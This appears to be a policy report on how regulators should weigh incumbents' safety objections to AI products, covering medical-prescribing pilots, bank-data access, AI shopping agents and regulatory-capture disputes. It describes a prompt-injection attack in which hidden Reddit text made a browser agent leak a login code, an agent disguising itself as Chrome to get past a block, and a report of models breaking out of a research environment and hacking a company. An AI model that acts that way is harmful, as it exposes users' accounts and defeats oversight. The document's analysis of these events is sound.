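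There has been less than one harm-related complaint per 1,000 services. This is some evidence against the prediction that such businesses would injure large numbers of clients. But complaints undercount injuries, especially in law. If, to use invented figures, there were one complaint per 2,000 services and only one injured client in 50 complained, the true injury rate would be 1 in 40.

A complaint rate is more useful when compared with another, such as the rate for ordinary law firms handling the same kind of work. The comparison would still be unfair if the sandbox made complaining easier, for example by giving every client a link to a form. Many participants had lawyers doing the work, so their record is weak evidence about software that gives legal advice by itself. A regulator who wants to know how often clients get bad service should have independent lawyers grade a random sample of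 the work.

### Designing a trial that both sides would accept

A trial persuades people only if they agreed beforehand that its results would count. The medical board had reason to dismiss the five-month results because Doctronic's physicians produced them, but Doctronic could reasonably complain that the board never said what result would satisfy it. One member, Craig Davis, told the May meeting what information would ease his concerns. Asking every objector for this before the launch would have taken the state an afternoon.

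The reviewers who grade the decisions shouldn't work for the company or earn money from renewals. The board and the company could each nominate some reviewers and reject some of the other side's. The company can pay for the work, but the money should go through the state. Utah has moved in this direction. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October pilots came with outside evaluators. In the Nolla pilot, two independent physicians must approve each early prescription.

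The simplest way to include a human comparison group is to send the same requests to the software and to ordinary clinics, remove anything that shows who made each decision, and have the reviewers count dangerous errors. This also avoids a problem with measuring how often the software agrees with reviewers, as Legion's pass mark does. That mark allows four disagreements in 250 cases. Software whose true agreement rate is 99% would pass about 89% of the time, and software at 97% about 13% of the time, so the mark separates the two well. But if competent doctors agree with each other only 90% of the time, safe software could fail, and software that copies the reviewers' bad habits could pass.

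The comparison needs more cases than Utah used. Suppose clinics make a dangerous error in 2% of renewals, and both sides agree that the software is acceptable if it is no more than one percentage point worse. If the software is in fact just as good, an 80% chance of showing this (at the 5% level) takes about

6.18 × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 2,400

renewals in each group. That is feasible for a busy service. Rarer errors would need far more, so the trial should concentrate on riskier drugs, where errors matter most and are probably more common.

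Researchers would have to follow patients for longer to test the board's warning about outdated treatment. They could randomly assign willing patients to the software or to the usual process, then check their records a year later for overdue tests, outdated drugs, hospital visits and gaps in their medication supply. The case for the pilot depends on preventing those gaps. The office's memo cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication, but nobody knows how many deaths easier refills would prevent. The same records would show whether patients who use the software skip checkups, as Mello feared.

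**Planted errors.** The state could also test Public Citizen's worry that hurried physicians will approve whatever the software recommends. It could slip 100 wrong recommendations into the reviewers' queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching a pharmacy. If the physicians caught 60, the true share of errors they catch would probably be between about 50% and 70%, which is precise enough to tell whether they are reviewing the recommendations or just approving them. Invented patients with hidden drug interactions could test both the software and the clinics.

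**Stopping rules.** The office can end the Doctronic pilot at any time, which is useful in an emergency but doesn't establish which results would end it. A rule written in advance would keep the company and the board from arguing after a bad month about whether the errors were tolerable. For example, the trial could pause if reviewers find ten dangerous errors in 250 renewals. That rule would wrongly stop a product with a 2% error rate about 3% of the time and catch one with a 5% rate about 80% of the time. Any death or serious injury that a renewal may have caused should pause the trial immediately, regardless of the error count. Utah's newer care pilots have a similar rule. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing everything.

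The agreement should also say what happens if the product passes. Otherwise an incumbent can keep asking for another trial, and the temporary waiver may never become permanent. A company can also abuse the process by changing its software after winning approval. Mello warned of this "scope creep," in which a product gets close scrutiny once and then expands. If the company makes a major update or adds a new class of drugs, review of every renewal should resume until the new version passes the same test.

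A good trial won't settle every objection. Fewer software errors won't persuade a physician who believes that only people should practice medicine. A trial of a few thousand patients also can't rule out very rare injuries, so the state would have to keep counting injuries after approval, as it does with drugs and cars. But the board said it stopped the pilot because renewals without a clinician's judgment would harm patients, and this kind of trial could show whether they do so more often than the renewals patients get now.

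## Judge security claims when the incumbent controls access

Utah could run its trial because licensing rules, which a state can waive, were the main thing keeping Doctronic out. In finance and online shopping, the incumbent often controls access itself. A budgeting assistant needs the customer's bank records, and a shopping assistant needs access to the customer's store account. The bank or retailer can block that access by changing its software, prices or terms of service, without asking a board or legislature to act.

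Banks and retailers also raise a different safety objection, arguing less that the software is incompetent than that it lets thieves in. Tests are a weaker guide to that risk. If software makes few errors in a random sample of prescription renewals, it will probably make few in the next thousand. But a thief looks for a message that fools the software and then sends it to everyone. A regulator therefore has to look at how the access works and who pays when it goes wrong, as well as at test results.

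### The rule on customers' bank data

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation, requires banks to give customers their transaction data on request. It also directs the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) to set standards for this, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Says Data Aggregators Should Pay Fees*.

Most apps get the data through an aggregator, a company such as Plaid that connects apps to banks. In the older method, called screen scraping, the customer gives the aggregator a bank password, and the aggregator's software logs in and copies what it finds. In the newer method, the customer logs in at the bank's own site, and the bank issues a digital token that gives access only to the agreed data. The customer can cancel the token without changing the password.

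The CFPB's October 2024 rule let customers demand their data from banks, card issuers and some payment processors, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* (2025). Banks had to send the data for free to any app the customer authorized. An app could collect only what its service needed and had to renew the customer's permission every year. A bank could still refuse an app over a specific security risk, as long as it applied the same standard to every applicant.

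### The banks' lawsuit

Banks sued on the day the CFPB adopted its open banking rule, Payments Dive reported. They argue that the law requires them to share data with the customer but not with middlemen, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. Dodd-Frank defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative," so the question is whether a company selling an app counts as the customer's representative. The banks' argument doesn't depend on whether any app has leaked data.

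Their security argument is that every company with a copy of a customer's records is another place to steal them from. Suppose, with invented figures, that any holder of the data has a 2% chance of a breach each year. A customer whose records are only at the bank faces a 2% risk. If five apps also hold copies, and the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%.

This is a good reason to limit what apps collect and how long they keep it, as the rule did. It is a weaker reason to refuse access, because many customers would go back to giving apps their passwords, which expose much more than a token does.

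The banks also have a fair complaint about liability. A customer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days usually owes at most $50 for unauthorized transfers, and the bank absorbs the rest. So a bank could have to refund a theft that began with an app's carelessness. The CFPB left banks and apps to settle by contract who should ultimately pay.

The bureau has changed its position twice. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, it asked the court to throw out its own rule, and on July 29 it asked for a pause to rewrite the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration*. In August it invited comments on who may act as a customer's representative, how to handle fees, and the risks to data security and privacy. Payments Dive pointed out that these questions matched concerns in the banks' lawsuit. In October 2025 the federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau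 from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite.

That order matters when judging later claims about the rule. In *Your bank data are being stolen* (July 2026), Marchand argued that the rule had forced banks to share data with aggregators and raised the risk of identity theft. But by then the bureau couldn't enforce the rule, and banks were sharing data under their own contracts, so any thefts that followed are evidence about those contracts.

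### What JPMorgan wanted to charge

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, planned to charge aggregators for customers' data. The bank said the fees would offset the cost of keeping a secure system. According to Forbes, its first proposal would have cost the aggregator Plaid about $300 million a year, more than three-quarters of Plaid's 2024 revenue. CNBC, citing an internal JPMorgan memo, reported that aggregators sent the bank 1.89 billion requests in June 2025 and that customers initiated only 13% of them.

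Those figures allow a rough check on the price. If Plaid had sent every one of those requests, at the same pace all year, it would have paid

$300 million / (12 × 1.89 billion) ≈ 1.3 cents per request.

Plaid sent only some of the requests, so its average price must have been higher. Whether that is too much depends on what it costs the bank to answer a request, which outsiders can't tell. JPMorgan also had a commercial reason to discourage some apps. Aggregators make it easier for shoppers to pay merchants directly from a bank account, and card issuers then lose the fees they earn on card payments.

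CNBC reported that by November 2025 JPMorgan had signed paid agreements with the aggregators behind more than 95% of the requests, at lower prices than it first proposed. These companies kept their access once they agreed to pay, so price was probably a bigger obstacle than security risk. The contracts aren't public, though, and may contain new security terms.

In comments on the rewrite of the open banking rule, a coalition of crypto, fintech and retail groups asked the CFPB to keep the ban on fees and warned that charges could cut off digital wallets, according to Particle.news' *CFPB Weighs Fees as Final Comments Land on Open Banking Rule*. Some coalition members would have had to pay the fees, directly or through an aggregator, so the coalition was no more neutral than JPMorgan. Consumer Reports, which had no such fees to pay, asked for free access and stronger privacy and security protections.

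The CFPB sent its new open banking proposal to the White House for review in August 2026 without releasing the text (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). In June, the law firm Ballard Spahr reported that the bureau was considering letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones (described in PYMNTS, *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*). Experts expect either banks or fintech companies to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

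Charging for requests above a free allowance would affect AI products more than most, and those that check most often for fraud would pay the most. Suppose each customer gets 100 free requests a month and the bank charges one cent for each one after that. A lender that checks an account once pays nothing. An AI assistant that looks for suspicious charges every hour makes 720 requests in a 30-day month and pays $6.20 per customer, which could easily be more than it earns.

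### How much fraud and how many breaches

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission. About $2.1 billion of that went through bank transfers and payments, more than through any other payment method. Banks are right that the threat is large, but in many of these scams the victim sends the money with no app involved, so the total is very weak evidence of how much data sharing adds to fraud.

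Both fintech companies and banks have had data breaches. In 2020 hackers took records of about 7.5 million users of the banking app Dave through a former supplier. Plaid agreed to pay $58 million to settle claims that it had collected more data than it needed and used login screens that looked like the banks' own. Among banks, the 2014 breach at JPMorgan exposed contact details for 76 million households, and the 2019 breach at Capital One affected about 100 million Americans.

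The most relevant evidence would compare fraud among customers who link their accounts to apps with fraud among similar customers who don't. In the memo that CNBC described, JPMorgan claimed that payments set up through aggregators led to more fraud claims. Even if that is correct, people who link accounts may make more payments online, or riskier ones. JPMorgan could make a much stronger case by publishing fraud rates for the same customers before and after they linked an account.

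### What companies allow AI agents to do

An AI agent that acts in a customer's account poses a bigger risk than an app that only reads data, because it can spend money. The best-documented danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent obeys them as if they came from its user. In August 2025 researchers at Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, to summarize the page. Comet's assistant fetched a login code from the user's email and posted it where an attacker could read it. Brave makes a competing browser, but others could repeat the test.

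Banks commonly tell customers not to share passwords, so a customer who lets an agent log in may be breaking the account agreement. The card networks have been more welcoming. In 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced systems in which an approved agent identifies itself and pays with a token in place of the card number. Retailers disagree with one another:

| Company | Policy on outside AI agents | What it stands to gain |
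|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blocks several, including some of OpenAI's | Keeps shoppers on pages where it sells ads and runs its own assistant |
| eBay | Bans shopping agents | Plans its own AI tools |
| Walmart | Agreed to sell through ChatGPT and link customers' accounts | Sales from ChatGPT's users |
| Visa and Mastercard | Allow approved agents to pay | Fees on each card payment |

The eBay entry comes from Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools* (2026), and the Walmart entry from EMARKETER. Each policy matches its owner's commercial interest, so a regulator can't judge from the policies alone whether agents are dangerous. Walmart's decision shows that a large retailer thought it could manage the risk with a partner it chose.

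### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Comet's assistant can shop on Amazon through the customer's own account. It takes screenshots of the page on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Perplexity agreed in November 2024 to stop placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. According to Kaba, Amazon discovered Perplexity's assistant, Comet, in its store in August 2025, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. The two companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly disguised the assistant.

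The letter mixes security with other complaints. Kaba cited reports that prompt injection and phishing could make Comet harm its users, and he objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for their security. He also complained that Comet might miss the best price and didn't offer to add items to an existing delivery. Customers can judge those inconveniences for themselves. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon also argued that it has to filter out ad views by AI before billing advertisers, which is a cost to Amazon but doesn't endanger shoppers.

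Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the order on August 4. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the federal anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorization. He found that the customer entered Amazon's computers, because the assistant is a tool and not a person, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. He added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

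The court also examined the security evidence, which is more useful to a regulator. Perplexity argued that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with them. Only one of the risks the expert described involved a shopping site, which wasn't Amazon. Smith called the cyber-risk argument weak, though he accepted that the expert gave it some support. He was asking whether Amazon would suffer harm serious enough to justify an emergency order, so the ruling doesn't show that Comet is safe. For example, a hidden instruction that got Comet to leak a customer's email would harm the customer but might not harm Amazon.

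The ruling is also narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, and whether she would rule differently if a company had more control over its agent. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, says the ruling covers agents that run on a shopper's own machine. An agent that logs in from its developer's servers might fare worse.

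The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, backed Amazon's request for a rehearing and argued that the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent's acts, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused the request on September 10. The case has gone back to the district court and Amazon has amended its complaint, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), but neither side has yet won at trial.

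### Whether partners who pay face the same standard

An incumbent that drops its security objection when a company pays or becomes a partner should be able to name the protection it got in return. A regulator can ask for the written security requirements, the list of applicants that failed them, and the terms the incumbent gives its own affiliates. JPMorgan, for example, partly owns the aggregator Akoya, so a regulator could check whether Akoya faces the same tests and prices as Plaid.

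Amazon's own conduct deserves the same scrutiny. Its Buy For Me feature lets customers buy from other companies' websites without leaving Amazon's app, according to Stan Ventures. In January 2026 CNBC reported that some small retailers had found their products offered this way without their consent. Amazon let them opt out, which meant its agent could shop at a store until the store objected. It had not allowed Perplexity's agent to do the same. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

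An incumbent that applies its security rules inconsistently may still be right about the danger. Some differences in treatment are also legitimate, since a retailer knows more about a partner it has audited than about an outsider it hasn't. In that case, the regulator should ask whether the outsider could get the same audit.

### Whether certification or a secure interface would be enough

Banks can address the objection that apps hold customers' passwords by giving the apps access tokens instead. In 2019 PNC, a large US bank, tightened its security, which stopped Plaid from linking PNC customers' accounts to the payment app Venmo. The Wall Street Journal reported that PNC suggested Zelle, a rival payment service that PNC partly owns. PNC may have had a real fraud problem, but a secure connection for Plaid would have dealt with the password risk without moving customers to Zelle.

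Amazon's central demand was that Perplexity's shopping agent, Comet, identify itself through its user-agent string, a label that identifies the visiting software to a website. This narrow request would help Amazon trace fraud, but the same label would let Amazon block the agent entirely, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to refuse. A legislator could require agents to identify themselves and also require large platforms to give a specific security reason for blocking one that does. Shared standards would make this easier. Modern Retail (2026) reported in April that Amazon had approved one, known as UCP.

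Certification is less convincing as a defense against prompt injection, because an agent that correctly identifies itself can still be fooled. Certifiers would have to test the agent with repeated attacks, including after each update. They could also require it to ask the customer before paying a new recipient or spending more than a set amount, which would limit the loss when an attack succeeds.

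### Who bears the loss

An incumbent that has to refund fraud has a real reason to control access. Its expected losses also put a limit on the fee that security can justify. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has one million accounts linked to apps and spends $3 million a year on the secure connection. Each year the links cause one extra theft per 2,000 accounts, averaging $900, and the bank refunds all of them. Its total cost is

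$3,000,000 + 500 × $900 = $3.45 million,

or $3.45 per account. If the bank charges $15, it should explain the other $11.55. It may be entitled to some return on its investment, but that is an argument about price and not about safety.

It's less clear who would pay for an AI agent's mistake. Federal rules generally don't treat a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the password or card to the person who made it. Those rules were written for people, and a court could treat an agent as Smith did, as a tool through which the customer acts. A customer whose agent fell for a fake store might then have no right to a refund from the bank. The developer's terms may also disclaim responsibility for the loss, as Kaba says Perplexity's did for data security. Regulators could make developers responsible for losses from hijacked agents and require them to carry insurance, as Garfield AI must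 in England. The insurer would then have money at stake in judging how dangerous the agent is.

### AI and licensed financial advice

Software that gives investment advice also faces a licensing barrier. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a business that gives advice about securities for pay generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, and it must act in its clients' best interest. The law applies whether a person or a program produces the advice. Automated services that choose portfolios, often called robo-advisers, have registered this way for years, so an AI adviser already has a legal route into the market. The firm offering the software registers and is responsible for its mistakes.

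General chatbots are harder to classify. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters don't have to register as investment advisers. A chatbot that recommends funds after asking about someone's age and savings looks much less like a newsletter, but it's unsettled whether its maker is in the business of advising on securities. Registration doesn't guarantee honest claims about AI. In March 2024 two registered advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had misrepresented their use of AI.

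Advisers' associations don't appear to have campaigned for a ban on AI advice like the one therapists' groups won in Nevada. Their best-known fight over AI was against restrictions on their own members. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralize conflicts of interest in the predictive technology they use with investors. The Investment Adviser Association opposed the proposal, and the SEC withdrew it in June 2025. The Financial Planning Association has sought legal protection for the title "financial planner" since 2022. Depending on the wording, that protection could stop an AI product from using the title, but not from giving advice.

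## Examine the charge of protectionism too

Perplexity answered Amazon's security complaint by accusing Amazon of promoting its own AI tools. Medical boards, optometrists and bar associations get much the same reply when they object to a new product. The people who make this charge of protectionism usually have money at stake too, and proving the charge wouldn't show that their product is safe. Some investors also accuse leading AI companies of wanting strict rules to keep newcomers out.

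### Andreessen's bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Marc Andreessen (2023), co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used Yandle's theory to explain the demand for AI safety rules. His Baptists sincerely expect AI to cause a disaster, and he blamed their fears on a "moral panic" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). His bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He said that people paid to warn about AI are probably bootleggers too.

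By that standard Andreessen is also a bootlegger, because his firm invests in startups that strict rules would burden. But a rule can be good even if bootleggers support it. Andreessen also made an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He asked people who predict that AI will kill everyone to give a testable hypothesis and say what would prove it false. It is fair to ask the same of any objector.

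Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* uses hammers to illustrate a broader case made by defenders of open-source AI. A government worried about people hitting each other could require a license to buy a hammer, or it could let anyone buy one and punish assault. The second policy is a less restrictive alternative, and for hammers it is clearly better. It works less well if one user of an AI model could cause thousands of deaths, since punishing that person afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

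### Altman's request for a license

Three weeks before Andreessen's essay, Sam Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. The agency could also "take that license away," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also backed licensing and compared it to a driving test, Reason reported.

Critics quickly called this a bid to shut out competitors. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, told the Washington Examiner that startups might not have the time or cash to get through the process. Econlib, an economics site, argued that OpenAI could keep its profits high either by constantly improving ChatGPT or, more cheaply, by having the government limit the number of competitors.

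Altman replied that "regulatory capture is bad" and that the rules should apply only above a capability threshold, which would leave small startups and open-source models alone (*Should AI development require a license* quotes the reply). A threshold answers much of the objection, but only while it stays above what small companies can build. If the cost of reaching a given capability halved every year, a model that cost $100 million when the rule passed would cost

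$100 million / 2⁵ ≈ $3 million

five years later, and the rule would then cover many startups it had originally exempted. A regulator should therefore ask who will update the threshold, and how often.

Congress didn't create the agency. In May 2025 Altman told senators that ill-considered regulation shouldn't slow down American AI, according to Fortune (2025).

### The accusations against Anthropic

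In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks, a venture capitalist, had an interest of his own (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

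The best evidence for Sacks's charge comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" it and other leading developers already followed. The requirements include publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents to the state within 15 days. A company that already does these things loses little when the law requires them, but a competitor that doesn't will have to start paying for them.

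Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic's own revenue was already running at $7 billion a year. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups because tens of thousands of them are its customers. That argument is weaker, because the startups that buy Anthropic's models aren't the ones that build competing models.

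A rough calculation shows how much the exemption matters. Suppose that complying costs any company $2 million a year, an invented figure. Without the exemption, a startup with revenue of $10 million would spend 20% of it on compliance. With the exemption it spends nothing, and a company just above the threshold spends

$2 million / $500 million = 0.4%.

Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, would spend about 0.003% of it. The law still favors the largest companies a little, but a cost of 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to drive anyone out of the market.

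Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, set out both sides of the argument when it resumed in August 2026. Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down leading AI companies and help smaller ones. Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI," where models would wait for approval while China went ahead. Kahn wrote that San Francisco regulates restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them, though he thought large chains probably found it easier to comply.

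Sacks's argument is stronger against an approval agency than against SB 53. A company with six months of cash can't survive a seven-month wait for approval, however low the fee. The comparison with restaurants doesn't show that requiring approval for AI would be harmless, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a leading model.

### The opposite accusation

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and this time safety advocates accused the company of asking for too little. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a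 cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. Both would require outside evaluators and override state laws such as SB 53. But evaluators under Anthropic's draft could certify themselves, so developers could hire the most lenient one. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to weigh the harm to its developer and users, but the draft didn't require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thought the draft's provisions on companies' security were better than FRONTIER's.

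Anthropic had a clear interest in limiting the government's power to block models. In June the government had used export controls to suspend access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that such a power "should be guarded against abuse." He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes his reply and argues that courts should review a block after it takes effect, because some AI disasters would be irreversible.

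A company can be guilty of both charges if it wants strict rules for others and light ones for itself. But the draft is poor evidence for Sacks's version, because weak evaluators and rare blocking orders would help Anthropic's rivals too.

### What the companies asked for

The requests that the two companies have made are better evidence than either side's description of them.

| Year | Request | Likely effect on rivals |
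|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI asked EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk | Lighter duties for them too |
| 2023 | OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency | Could shut out companies that couldn't get a license |
| 2024 | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill | Lighter duties for them too |
| 2024 | Anthropic asked for a milder SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs | Lighter duties than in the original bill |
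| 2025 | OpenAI asked the US government to ban models from the Chinese company DeepSeek | Would shut out a competitor |
| 2025 | Anthropic opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | State laws still apply to them |
| 2025 | Anthropic supported SB 53 | Same duties for large rivals, few or none for small ones |
| 2026 | Anthropic circulated its draft federal bill | Outside evaluation, but fewer state rules and blocking orders |

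Only the licensing agency and the DeepSeek ban would clearly have kept competitors out. Most of the other requests would have loosened the rules for the whole industry. These are well-known examples, not a full count, but they suggest that a regulator should worry at least as much about weak rules as about strict ones.

*Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 with its support for the weaker SB 53, but leaves out the company's later, cautious approval of the amended SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

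The companies also spend money on elections. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reported that Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that favors AI regulation. Leading the Future, a rival group with links to OpenAI, helped defeat a congressional candidate whom Anthropic's side supported. This spending shows that regulation matters to the donors, but it is not evidence of which rules are good.

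### Research on how AI companies influence policy

The first systematic study found little concern about strict rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in early 2024 with policy experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this tactic made no sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars. Another thought AI companies weren't yet trying to build regulatory barriers because their products weren't yet commercially successful.

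That last reason no longer holds, since Anthropic and OpenAI now have very large revenues to protect. The number of AI lobbyists has also grown, and California now has a law for companies to shape. Wei and colleagues interviewed nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models, and they counted what experts mentioned, not what companies did. But the experts' fear of weak rules fits the later dispute over Anthropic's draft well.

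Their definition of regulatory capture excludes a good rule that a company lobbied for and a bad rule that legislators wrote on their own.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that safety work can itself serve as a lobbying tool in two ways. First, a technology can take a company's conduct outside an existing law. For example, a company that encrypts messages so that it can't read them has little to hand over when the police ask. Second, a technology can influence future laws. OpenAI and Anthropic have presented their tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments, but described the science of testing as "nascent" when legislators proposed binding rules.

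Both positions can be honest, since a test may be good enough to guide a company but too immature to write into a statute. Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety measures fail. Based on their argument, a regulator can ask whether the company would accept a penalty for breaking its own commitment. Anthropic supported SB 53, which imposes such penalties, and that support counts against the suspicion that its safety framework was only a way to avoid regulation.

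Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular new technology tend to entrench the companies that already dominate it. Legislators know less than the industry, so they ask it for help, and large companies recommend standards that match what they already do. His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A real estate developer had threatened to put a strict privacy measure to voters, so legislators rushed through a softer law, relying partly on language from lobbyists. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones.

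There is evidence for this effect elsewhere. A study he cites on the EU's privacy law estimated that about a third of the apps in Google's store left the market, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Some of those apps may have depended on collecting data that users would have preferred to keep private, so the number lost doesn't measure the harm to the public.

Dickinson would rather have courts apply old, general law, such as fraud and negligence law. This would solve less than it seems to in disputes with professions, because bans on unauthorized practice are also old and general. Bar officials used them against LegalZoom without any new law about software.

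### When fear of capture defeats a sound rule

A company that wants no rule can nearly always accuse a beneficiary of capture, because almost every rule helps somebody. Some writers on AI policy call this reverse regulatory capture. The tactic works best on people who distrust large companies, because they may help defeat a rule that those companies also oppose. Wei and colleagues questioned the sincerity of some capture accusations that seem to serve the accusers' own interests, citing Andreessen as an example.

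The usual advice is to be equally skeptical of companies that ask for regulation and companies that oppose it. Another suggestion is to check what people said before they had money at stake. Altman passes that check on one point, because he called for governments to regulate advanced AI in a blog post in early 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI. But this only helps judge his sincerity.

The idea of reverse capture can also be abused. A company that really is trying to shut out rivals can dismiss its critics by saying they only want to avoid regulation. Each side can question the other's motives indefinitely, so the regulator eventually has to ask for evidence.

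### Ask both sides for the same evidence

A rule of thumb is to ask both parties for the same kinds of evidence, and not to count either party's motives in the other's favor.

| Subject | Ask the party that wants the restriction | Ask the party that calls it protectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Whom does the product hurt, and how often? | What tests show that it is no worse than the alternatives? |
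| Fit | Why wouldn't a narrower rule work? | Which safe products would the rule exclude? |
| Consistency | Would you accept this rule for your own service? | What narrower rule would you accept? |
| Change of mind | What result would make you drop the objection? | What result would make you withdraw the product? |

The rule gives sensible results in earlier disputes. It would have gone against North Carolina's dentists over teeth whitening and against Done, a telehealth company, over stimulant prescriptions. A regulator who always sided with either incumbents or challengers would have gotten one of those cases wrong. In the dispute over online eye tests, the rule would have called for collecting evidence about missed disease.

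These cases are easier to judge than SB 53 because their outcomes were already known. The company's opponents would need to name a developer that the law keeps out, and the exemption makes that difficult. Its supporters would need to show that a serious harm is likely and that publishing safety frameworks reduces it. Kahn reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which is some evidence of the harm. There is much less evidence that publishing a framework would have prevented the hack. SB 53 therefore looks like a cheap rule with an unproven benefit, which is a different criticism from protectionism.

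Asking both sides the same questions can still favor one of them. A small company may be unable to pay for the trial that a large medical association demands, so the state may have to fund it. People who warn about a disaster that has never happened can't count past victims, so a regulator should accept evidence of earlier steps toward it, such as a model escaping its controls. If the possible harm is irreversible, it's also reasonable to act on weaker evidence than a dispute over prescription refills would require.

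### Rules for one's own industry and for someone else's

An AI company that asks for AI regulation usually has to obey the rule it requests, whereas a medical association that asks for a ban on AI prescribing mostly restricts other people. A request is somewhat better evidence of a real concern if it would add to the sponsor's own burdens. The likely abuses also differ. An industry writing its own rules may make them too weak, or too expensive for all but its largest members to follow. A profession objecting to a challenger is more likely to ask for a rule that is too broad, such as one reserving the work for its own members.

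A company can resist restrictions on its own product while seeking them on a rival's. OpenAI defended ChatGPT against Nippon Life's lawsuit partly by arguing that it widens access to justice, and according to Dickinson, OpenAI also urged the government to ban DeepSeek's models. There is little reason to trust an incumbent in the first dispute less than OpenAI in the second, since each was asking the state to restrict a rival.

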